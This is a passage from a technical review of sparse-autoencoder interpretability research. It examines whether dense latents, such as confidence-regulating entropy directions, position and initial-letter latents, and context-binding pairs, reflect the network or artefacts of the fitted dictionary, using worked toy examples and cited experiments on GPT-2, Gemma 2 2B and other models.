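2. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by the larger r, so u shrinks.
3. Every token's score shrinks by the same factor, and so do the gaps between scores.
4. The probabilities become more even and entropy rises, but the tokens keep their order.

For example, suppose a model has only two tokens and three entries in its residual vector. After normalisation, the score of token A is 4 times the first entry, the score of token B is 4 times the second, and the unembedding ignores the third. The vector (3, 4, 0) gives scores of 4.16 and 5.54, so B has a probability of 80% and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If a layer writes 12 into the third entry, the scores fall to 1.60 and 2.13. B is still more likely, but its probability falls to 63% and the entropy rises to 0.95 bits. The third entry affects the scores only through the normalisation factor r, so if r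 stayed at its old value, the scores would still be 4.16 and 5.54.

Researchers can use the last observation to test whether a part of the model works through normalisation. If it does, its effect should mostly disappear when they hold the divisor fixed. Stolfo and colleagues applied this test to entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had noticed in the last MLP. These neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores, which is puzzling because training penalises large weights and should shrink any that do nothing.

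Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over a sample of 25,600 tokens and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries, but the same argument applies. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, although the effects varied between models.

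One of the GPT-2 neurons shows how this mechanism can be useful. It slightly increases the loss when the model is confident and right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Models normally become very confident in the copy, since each next token has already appeared. When the researchers kept this neuron from rising above its average for the first pass, entropy in the copy fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. The neuron's activation dropped when they disabled attention heads that detect repetition (attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer). Based on this link, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that entropy neurons may help regulate copying from the context.

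Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism independently in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the variable divisor with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and retrained briefly after each replacement. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss, as the mechanism predicts. The model also became overconfident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The same retraining with LayerNorm left in place reduced the neurons' effect but did not eliminate it, so part of the change may come from the retraining. Baroni and colleagues think the overconfidence is too large to be caused only by the loss of these neurons.

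Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which affect confidence by changing the scores directly, moving the output towards or away from the general frequencies of tokens in text. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to move towards these frequencies. Entropy neurons don't account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, even though the two differ in confidence.

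### The latents that carry confidence

Sun and colleagues asked whether some dense latents in an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B reconstruct the part of the residual stream that least affects the unembedding's output. For each latent, they computed how much of its encoder vector's length lies in the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least. The share was 0.2 or more for only about 65 of the 16,000 latents (0.4%). Three quarters of these are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

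The label "nullspace" describes these latents only loosely. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction would have a share of about 0.07. A share of 0.2 is three times that, but it still leaves 96% of the vector's squared length outside the ten directions. These latents activate on tokens with no readable pattern, so researchers have to infer their function from interventions.

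Sun and colleagues selected the latents with a share above 0.3 and replaced the residual stream's value along each decoder direction with a constant. On a sample of 10,000 tokens, some of these replacements changed output entropy much more than the same operation on 50 random latents. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing its direction lowered entropy. The change was much smaller when they froze the RMSNorm divisor. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite partner, 13748, correlates strongly with output entropy.

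The evidence for this pair is better than for any of the position latents. The pair follows a quantity that has a value on every token, and changing it affects the output, largely through a known mechanism. But the result doesn't extend to the whole class, so it would be wrong to conclude that 40% of the dense latents in the last layer regulate confidence. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them carry a signal related to attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads focus on by default.

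### Content words and initial letters

Some latents are dense because they represent something common. In the early layers, many dense latents are active mainly on words that carry content. Sun and colleagues tested this by running the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. Most single tags predicted the latents' activity poorly, although nouns and proper nouns together predicted it fairly well. A broader category of "meaningful words", which combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, reached a score of about 0.8 for many latents.

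The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of prediction. When the predictor and the outcome are both yes or no, the AUC is the average of two rates, here the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean that a fifth of the tokens in each group contradict the label. The category doesn't quite fit one pair of latents in layer 2. One is active on content-heavy words, and the other on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which the category counts as meaningful.

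A similar latent appears in a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its activations. In Anthropic's April 2025 research notes, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the transcoder's ten densest features and found plausible meanings for six. The densest responds to content words, and others respond to newlines, commas, or places where a sentence could end. They were surprised that such broad features remained in a dictionary of 30 million entries, because larger dictionaries usually split broad features into narrower ones.

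This supports the view that some dense latents are interpretable, but it only weakly supports Sun and colleagues' particular classes. Of the Claude features, only the content-word feature resembled a latent in an earlier study by the same group. Some difference is expected because one tool describes what a layer's vector contains and the other describes what the MLPs add.

In the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, another group of latents raises or lowers the scores of tokens with the same initial letter. For each latent, Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens whose scores its decoder direction raises most and the 100 whose scores it lowers most. In 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens in one of these lists began with the same character. Only 21 of the 114 are dense, but those 21 make up 20% of the layer's dense latents.

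One latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Sun and colleagues list similar latents for M, T, D, I, U and C. The densities of all seven add up to 0.99, so on average about one of them is active per token. The next token starts with one of these letters much less than 99% of the time, so the latents can't simply indicate its first letter. They more likely adjust the probabilities of whole groups of candidate tokens, many of which don't end up in the text.

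The initial letter of the next token is an always-present variable with a couple of dozen common values. The SAE has one latent for each value, and sometimes narrower ones. For example, a latent for tokens that begin with BR is active on only 0.6% of tokens. So how finely the dictionary divides the variable partly determines whether its latents are dense or sparse.

### Directions whose content changes with the text

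Many dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. They seem to have a specific meaning within one document, but that meaning differs between documents. For example, latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are an opposite pair. In one text, latent 7541 was active on facts about a casino and latent 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, latent 7541 was active on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference.

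Sun and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe latent 7541 from five examples at a time. Its descriptions were precise when the examples came from a single text, such as mentions of a particular rock band, but vague when they came from different texts, such as references to specific named things. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may work like a register, a storage slot whose content depends on the text. The direction would then mark which of the text's topics is current without encoding the topic itself. Alternatively, the pair may have one fixed meaning that is so abstract that no one has put it into words.

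Sun and colleagues tested what these directions do by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model the first 400 or more tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active. The model then wrote one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's directions from the residual stream at the last token and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Gemini judged whether each continuation resembled one latent's phrases, resembled the other's, or did not clearly resemble either.

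A flip occurs when steering changes the verdict from one latent to the other. If steering only added randomness, about half of the flips would go in the intended direction. The share was 76.5% for latents 14906 and 14599 in layer 12, and 81.5% for a pair in layer 13. Sun and colleagues reported only pairs with at least 40 flips. By chance, 30 of 40 flips would go in the intended direction about once in a thousand attempts, so these directions very probably influence which topic the model continues with.

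Sun and colleagues then had Gemini repeat the judgements with example phrases from other texts. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2.4–5.1% with phrases from the same text to 53.1–79.8% with phrases from other texts. If each latent had a fixed and recognisable meaning, phrases from any text should have led to clear judgements.

But part of the increase would appear whatever the latent means, because the continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases about healthcare. Running the same test on ordinary sparse latents with known meanings would show how large that part is. A single fixed meaning, such as a contrast between background facts and current events, would also fit the casino and healthcare examples, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general property of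 this kind. The steering result is therefore good evidence that the directions have an effect, but much weaker evidence that their meaning changes.

Another explanation is that these latents are fragments of a slowly changing record of what the text is about. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that content accumulates over a text, so a late token may involve more concepts than an SAE's limit on active latents allows. Its alternative design splits each activation vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse part for what is new. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accumulates the activations of latents over successive tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the accumulated values of the slowest latents grouped exam questions by academic subject more clearly than the model's own activations did.

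If several dense latents jointly describe the subject of a text, their content would appear to change because each latent is being interpreted alone when it is only one coordinate of a multi-dimensional variable. It is an open question whether this applies to the context-binding latents, but researchers could test it by interpreting them as a group.

### Dense latents without a known meaning

The last of the six classes has a geometric description but no interpretation. A pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component across SAEs of different sizes and sparsities. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier workshop paper, reported more generally that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. But the fuller study found that, apart from this pair, dense latents lie mostly outside even the first five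 principal components, so they aren't simply the SAE's way of capturing variance.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. In the final layer, the nullspace and alphabet classes alone account for up to 60% of the dense latents, but many of the nullspace latents have no known function. Almost all of the interpretation comes from one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity at each layer. Gao and colleagues' results support the position class in a second model, and the work on entropy neurons supports the confidence mechanism in several models, but the context-binding class has no comparable support.

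The unexplained latents share some structure that persists through the middle layers of the model. Sun and colleagues compared the spaces that the densest latents (those active on more than 20% of tokens) span in different layers. The spaces are similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and they change sharply in the last few layers. By contrast, sets of randomly chosen sparse latents show almost no overlap between layers.

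Sun and colleagues offer two reasons why a dense latent might be hard to interpret. It may be a noisy mixture of several sparse features, in which case its density wouldn't correspond to any dense variable in the network. Or the dense latents may together span the right space but individually point in the wrong directions. Dense latents are often active at the same time, so an SAE can rebuild the same activations from many different combinations of them, and its loss does little to favor the combination the network uses.

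## Whether density comes from the network or from the fitted dictionary

If many combinations of dense latents reconstruct the same activations equally well, the density of any one latent may depend more on the SAE than on the network. Sun and colleagues still argue that density itself comes from the network. For their main evidence, they removed the dense part of the activations and trained an SAE on the remainder.

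### Removing the dense subspace and training again

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. They identified the SAE's dense latents and removed from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by these latents' directions. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

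At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that no new frequent latents appeared.

This is good evidence against one kind of artefact, in which some latents might become dense whatever the data, for instance because they get an early lead in training and then take part in most reconstructions. If that were the cause, new dense latents should have appeared in the remaining activations. A TopK SAE still had to activate latents on every token, but it mostly activated rarer ones. The dense latents therefore depend on something in the removed subspace.

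Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number stabilized within roughly the first 100,000 steps, so dense latents aren't caused by stopping training too early. They could still be an artefact of the loss, because longer training will keep them if a dictionary with dense latents has the lowest loss.

The retraining experiment also doesn't show that each dense latent matches a dense variable. Suppose a network has fifty independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, and their directions all share a common component. At least one of the fifty is active on about 40% of tokens. An SAE without enough active latents to represent the features separately could reconstruct the shared component with a single latent, active on about 40% of tokens. Removing that latent's direction would remove the shared component, and no new dense latent would replace it. This would match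 the experiment's result even though every feature is rare.

A related weakness is that the control matches the number of latents removed but probably not the variance removed. Sun and colleagues don't report whether it does. A latent that equals a on a fraction p of tokens and zero elsewhere has a variance of a²p(1 − p). For the same a, a latent active on 30% of tokens has 70 times the variance of one active on 0.3%. If TopK training produces dense latents wherever the variance is high, removing the dense subspace would remove their cause, while removing ordinary latents would leave it in place.

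Variance can't be the whole explanation, because most dense latents lie outside the largest principal components. Even so, a better control would remove ordinary directions that together hold as much variance as the dense subspace. If dense latents still appeared after that, something other than variance would have to distinguish the dense subspace.

### Opposite pairs and thresholds

Latents are never negative, so a variable that goes above and below its average needs a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* describes such pairs as together reconstructing specific directions of the residual stream.

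Sun and colleagues measure the pairing with a score for each latent i:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is a latent's encoder vector, d is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-copies would also score high, but the researchers found that scores close to 1 came only from pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

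Opposite pairs are evidence that the activations vary in both directions along these lines. A latent for French text has no opposite partner, because the amount of French in a text can't go below zero. The fifty rare features in the earlier example would also produce a latent without a partner if they all pointed in the same direction. Pairing therefore makes it less likely that a dense latent is a sum of rare features, though such features could still produce a pair if some pointed in each direction.

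But the density of the two latents depends on the SAE's threshold. Suppose a variable has a standard normal distribution, and one JumpReLU latent represents its positive values while another represents its negative values. Both latents output zero when the variable's magnitude is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Tokens on which each latent is active | Share of the variable's variance lost |
|---|---|---|
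| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 9.7% | 36% |

At a threshold of 1.3, the SAE is less accurate and neither latent counts as dense, but the network is unchanged and the variable still has a value on every token.

The best threshold depends on the penalty in the loss. With JumpReLU, an active latent adds λ to the loss and, if its direction overlaps with no other, reduces the squared error by the square of its value. Activating the latent therefore lowers the loss only when its value exceeds √λ, which is the best threshold. If λ is 1, a normal variable with a standard deviation of 2 gets two latents that are each active on 31% of tokens. Each is active on 16% of tokens if the standard deviation is 1, and on 2% if it is 0.5. All three variables are always present, so a latent's density partly reflects how wide the variable's range is compared with the penalty, and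 counting dense latents can miss always-present variables with a narrow range.

Density also depends on the constant vector c that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, because latents represent deviations from c. If c lies at the variable's mean, the SAE needs two latents, one for values above the mean and one for values below. If c lies two standard deviations below the mean, a single latent with a threshold of 0 covers nearly the whole range and is active on 98% of tokens. This may happen to some extent in practice. *High Frequency Latents* reports that frequent latents are unusually similar in direction to the constant vector, and Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents that closely align with it. Along those directions, the constant and the latents can partly substitute for each other, so the latents' density depends on how training divided the reconstruction between them.

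### Several exact dictionaries for one direction

So far the direction of the line has been fixed. An SAE can also rebuild a line exactly with latents that point well away from it. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations that vary only along one direction v. Let u be any direction at right angles to v, and take two decoder directions of length 1 at an angle θ on either side of v:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

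d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

To rebuild the activation a·v, where a is positive, the SAE gives both latents the value a/(2 cos θ). Their sum is then

a/(2 cos θ) · (d₊ + d₋) = a/(2 cos θ) · 2 cos θ · v = a·v

The two sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Negative values of a need another two latents, with directions opposite to these. Any angle below 90 degrees works with any choice of u, so there are infinitely many exact dictionaries. Two active latents are enough for each, so a TopK limit of two or more doesn't exclude any.

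Removing one of the two latents can do more damage than removing both. If a is 10 and cos θ is 0.2, both latents have the value 25.

| Latents removed | What remains along v | What remains along u | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 5 | 24.5 in one direction | 625 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Switching off one latent leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. A researcher who switched off latents one at a time would therefore conclude that each of the two was very important, although together they carry only a single number, which one latent could carry alone.

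A second training run could learn a different sideways direction. If that direction is at right angles to both u and v, and θ is the same, the cosine between any latent from one run and any latent from the other is 0.04 or −0.04. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but comparing them would show no latents in common.

Delisle and Tan looked for this effect in ten language models. They trained SAEs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. They counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They also ranked latents by how much the model's next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. The most important latents appeared to be the least reproducible. In GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, on average between 43.5 and 48 of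 the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The main cause was the first principal component, which accounts for more than 90% of the variance in these models. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents that were slightly aligned with this component, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, and almost none of them recurred across runs. A few dictionaries also had a latent that was almost exactly aligned with the component, and these latents recurred in every run.

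To test whether cancellation explained the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that was orthogonal to the first component. In four of the models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, so the damage did not come from losing the first component.

### A magnitude penalty and a separate first component

Tilted latents need larger values than a latent aligned with v. In the example, one aligned latent would have the value 10, while the two tilted latents' values add up to 50. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. A penalty on the sum of the latents' values should therefore reduce the ambiguity.

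When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on large values to TopK training in GPT-2 small, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error outside the first component hardly changed. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which also penalises large values, had a recurrence rate of at least 95% in the eight models where Delisle and Tan compared SAE designs.

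The number of latents with a moderate tilt towards the first component rose from 65 to about 1,307 per dictionary, so one aligned latent did not simply replace the tilted ones. The penalty made separate runs learn similar tilted latents, and most of them now recurred, whereas only 3% had done so before.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature of the network. Changing the loss can make runs agree by giving one solution a lower loss than the others, but that solution needn't be the one the network uses, and can even be a poor description. With a much stronger penalty in Pythia 1.4B, the share stayed at 98%, but only about 8 latents were active per token, and more than half of the variance outside the first component was unexplained.

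Delisle and Tan also tried removing the first component from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models whose important latents had reproduced poorly, the share of those latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They calculated the component directly, so the SAE no longer had to learn latents for it.

The ambiguity is less complete in real SAEs than in the proof. When Delisle and Tan started training with one latent already pointing along the first component, the median number of tiles in GPT-2 small fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the important latents recurred. But the error outside the component rose from 14.9% to 16.5% of the variance there. The tiles had evidently been helping to reconstruct that variance as well as the dominant direction. An SAE may therefore learn tilted latents because they do both, not only because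 the alternatives fit equally well.

How much of this applies to dense latents depends on the model, because Delisle and Tan selected tiles by direction and importance, not by density. In GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active latents lean towards the first component on the 1.4% of tokens with very large activations, but fewer than three do on other tokens. The dictionary has about 67 such latents, so each is active on only about 5% of tokens on average. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionary has a little over a hundred such latents, and about 27 are active on an ordinary token. Each is therefore active on about a quarter of tokens on average, so many of them must be dense. Most of the dense latents that an SAE finds in Qwen could therefore be tiles that another training run would replace with different ones.

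Gemma 2 2B, the main model that Sun and colleagues studied, is much less affected. Its first component holds about 78% of the variance in the middle layer, but this share falls to about 9% without the special token that marks the start of a text. In that layer, 87% of the important latents recurred with ordinary training, and 93.5% recurred after Delisle and Tan removed the component. The Gemma SAEs contained two latents that pointed closely along the component, which fits the pair of opposite latents that Sun and colleagues found there. Tiling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found. However, their retraining experiment used the last layer, and these figures are for the middle one.

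### Mixed features when too few latents are active

The number of latents an SAE may use on each token, called L0, can also change what the latents stand for. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting L0 too low can make every latent a mixture of features. Researchers usually assume instead that lowering L0 trades accuracy for simplicity and gives a rougher version of the same description.

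Their simplest test uses artificial data with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two are active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was negative, they included some of the opposite direction. Without correlation, no mixing occurred.

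A two-feature example shows why training moves the SAE away from the correct answer. Suppose f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both features have size 1 and are orthogonal, and the SAE may use only one latent per input.

| Dictionary | Average squared error | Density of each latent |
|---|---|---|
| one latent along f₁, one along f₂ | 0.4 | 80% in total |
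| one latent along f₁, one along f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 40% and 40% |

The correct dictionary loses one feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary has a separate latent for the combination, so it makes no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if two features sometimes occur together and the SAE can use only one latent, the correct dictionary doesn't have the lowest error. They also prove that small changes towards a mixture reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

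In the example's data, f₁ is present on 80% of inputs and f₂ on 40%, but both latents in the mixed dictionary have a density of 40%. These densities measure how often the combinations learned by the SAE occur, so they don't show how often f₁ occurs.

In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 features, each active on 5% to 34.5% of inputs, with about 11 active at once. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary under the same limit (4.88), but all its latents were mixtures of features. The latents for the most frequent features were especially distorted. An L0 of 18 also led to mixing, though many latents remained correct. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training fully repaired the dictionary, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

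Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect signs. The first is the average similarity between decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. The second is how well a few latents can predict labelled properties of a text, tested on more than a hundred tasks. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the predictions were best at an L0 of about 200, just above the range where the similarity rose sharply.

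Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is close to correct, the dense latents in these SAEs may well be mixtures, since a low L0 particularly distorts latents for frequent features. But the evidence for 200 is modest. In the Gemma layer, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, so it was better for excluding very low values than for identifying the best one. Good predictions show that latents are useful for the tested properties, which may not have included a dense variable such as position.

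There may also be no single correct L0. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. In the artificial data, every activation is also a sum of separate one-dimensional features. If some of the network's variables need several dimensions, the network has no counterpart to the correct dictionary in these tests, whatever the L0.

### Subspaces and axes across training runs

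SAEs often learn different latents from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the latents were shared between runs. A latent that doesn't recur might be noise, or it might be one of several possible axes for a region that every run finds.

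In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with nearly the same direction. Most latents recurred in almost every SAE, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The directions of these unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The unstable latents therefore lie in a region that recurs across SAEs, although the individual latents rarely do.

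However, the region effectively fills about 60% of the 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. The classifier's success on new SAEs is more convincing than this overlap. The unstable latents also fired rarely, with an average density of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They show that a subspace can recur without its axes, but they aren't dense latents.

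*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* directly reports the same pattern for dense latents. Their subspace is robust to the random seed, but the latents themselves are not. This fits Sun and colleagues' point that many combinations of dense latents work equally well.

If two uncorrelated normal variables have equal variance, for example, rotating the latents that represent them doesn't change the error, L0, or any latent's density. Every run could find the same plane, but the random seed would determine the axes.

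With other distributions, the SAE may consistently learn the wrong axes. Suppose a network represents two independent yes-or-no variables, such as whether a text is formal and whether it is fiction, as +1 or −1 on separate axes. If all four combinations are equally common, the activations are divided evenly among the corners of a square.

| Latents | Density of each of the four latents | Active latents per token | Error |
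|---|---|---|---|
| along the network's axes | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| turned by 45 degrees | 25% | 1 | 0 |

After the turn, each corner lies on an axis, so a single latent rebuilds it exactly. The turned dictionary is sparser and equally accurate, and separate training runs could all produce it. But each of its latents stands for a combination, such as formal fiction, rather than formality alone. If later layers read formality and fiction separately, the less sparse dictionary describes the network better.

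Even the subspace can recur only in part. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces of latents that lean towards the first component across runs, using a score that is 1 when two subspaces match exactly. The average score was 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B, where random subspaces would score 0.27, and 0.36 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where they would score 0.04. These latents weren't selected for density, so the figures don't contradict the workshop result.

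The results support the inference that a dense subspace can be a property of the network, but this doesn't extend to individual latents. The subspace's axes, and the densities along them, are properties of the fitted dictionary. Researchers can measure the subspace's dimension and the variance within it without choosing axes. The number of dense latents is a less reliable measure because it also depends on the threshold, the constant vector and L0. To show that the network uses a particular axis, researchers need evidence from outside the reconstruction. Interventions provide such evidence for one pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B by linking them to the model's confidence, but most dense latents have none.

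## Splitting one variable into many rarely active pieces

A dictionary can also lower density by using more latents for the same variable. If a hundred latents each cover a hundredth of a variable's range, each is rarely active, although the variable has a value on every token. The dense latents disappear even though the network has not changed.

### Position as one latent, 32 or 1,024

Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens and a description has to give each token's exact position. One latent can do this if its value is the position, from 1 to 1,024. Alternatively, 32 latents can each cover a block of 32 consecutive positions, with the active latent's value giving the place within the block. Or each position can have its own latent that is either on or off.

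| Latents | Density of each | L0 | Bits for which latent is active | Bits for its value | Total bits per token | Numbers in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2,304 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 73,728 |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2,359,296 |

The last column assumes that each latent's direction has 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B. Specifying an exact position always takes 10 bits, because there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible positions. Splitting the variable only moves those bits from the latent's value to the choice of active latent, while the dictionary grows a thousandfold.

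By the usual 10% definition, the first dictionary has one dense latent and the other two have none. Eleven blocks would be enough to bring every latent below the threshold. But the finer dictionaries don't explain the network better, so low density isn't evidence of a better explanation. The single latent directly shows that the network tracks position, while someone studying the 1,024 latents would first have to notice that they form a sequence.

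The SAE loss isn't lower for the single latent either. If all three dictionaries reconstruct equally well, a penalty on the number of active latents is the same for each, and the loss doesn't depend on dictionary size.

A real SAE can't split every variable in this way. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active where a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. If position lies along a straight line in activation space, a latent that is active at some point on the line but not everywhere is active for everything beyond a cutoff, so it can't be active only for a block in the middle. If position lies along a curve, a threshold can cut off a short arc, so curved variables are the natural place to look for splitting.

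### Covering a circle with latents

The simplest curved variable is a point on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such points. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs covered the circle with shorter arcs, and the loss fell slightly each time.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose as an idealisation that the decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and that the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly.

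| Latents on the circle | Density of each | L0 | Average sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 8.3% | 2 | 1.01 |

Two latents at a wide angle partly cancel, so their values have to add up to more than 1. Latents at a narrow angle cancel less, so their L1 penalty is lower. With 24 latents, none is dense, although L0 and the variable haven't changed. A trained SAE only approximates these figures because its encoder can't compute the ideal values exactly.

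The gain is small, but it can still outweigh the benefit of learning something new. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ of the N latents, the SAE minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the average loss on feature i when it is present. For a simple on-off feature of size 1, the loss falls from 1 to λ with the first latent, and further latents achieve nothing. For a circle, each extra latent brings a little more.

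Always-present variables are the most prone to splitting in this model because they occur on every token (pᵢ = 1). With λ at 0.1, going from 8 to 24 latents on an always-present circle lowers the loss by about 0.005 per token, or an average of 0.0003 for each added latent. Using one latent for an on-off feature lowers the loss by 0.9pᵢ. Splitting the circle therefore lowers the loss more per latent than representing a feature that occurs on fewer than about one token in 3,000.

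The number of latents that one variable takes up depends on its shape. A circle took up dozens of latents before the loss leveled off, while some higher-dimensional spheres took up at least 10,000. In one simulation with one such feature among many on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, and their own experiments give strong reason to doubt it. When the points varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. These latents probably formed opposite pairs along a set of axes. The likely reason is that a latent with a positive threshold covers a different range of angles at each distance. For example, a latent that is active within 45 degrees of its direction at distance 1 is active within 69 degrees at distance 2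 and never at distance 0.5. Only a threshold of zero covers the same angles at every distance, and a latent with that threshold is active for half of all directions.

An always-present circle whose intensity varies would then produce four latents, each active on half of all tokens, whereas the same circle at a fixed intensity could produce 24 latents that don't count as dense. The weekday circle in GPT-2 varies in intensity, which suggests that the varying case is realistic. But Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK ranks latents against one another, and scaling an activation doesn't change that ranking if the latents' biases are zero, so TopK SAEs might split a varying circle anyway.

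If an SAE splits a small shape into many pieces, the latents for neighbouring pieces should point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning never active in 250 million tokens. Very fine splitting therefore seems uncommon in these SAEs, although this test wouldn't detect coarser splitting.

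### A character count covered by ten features

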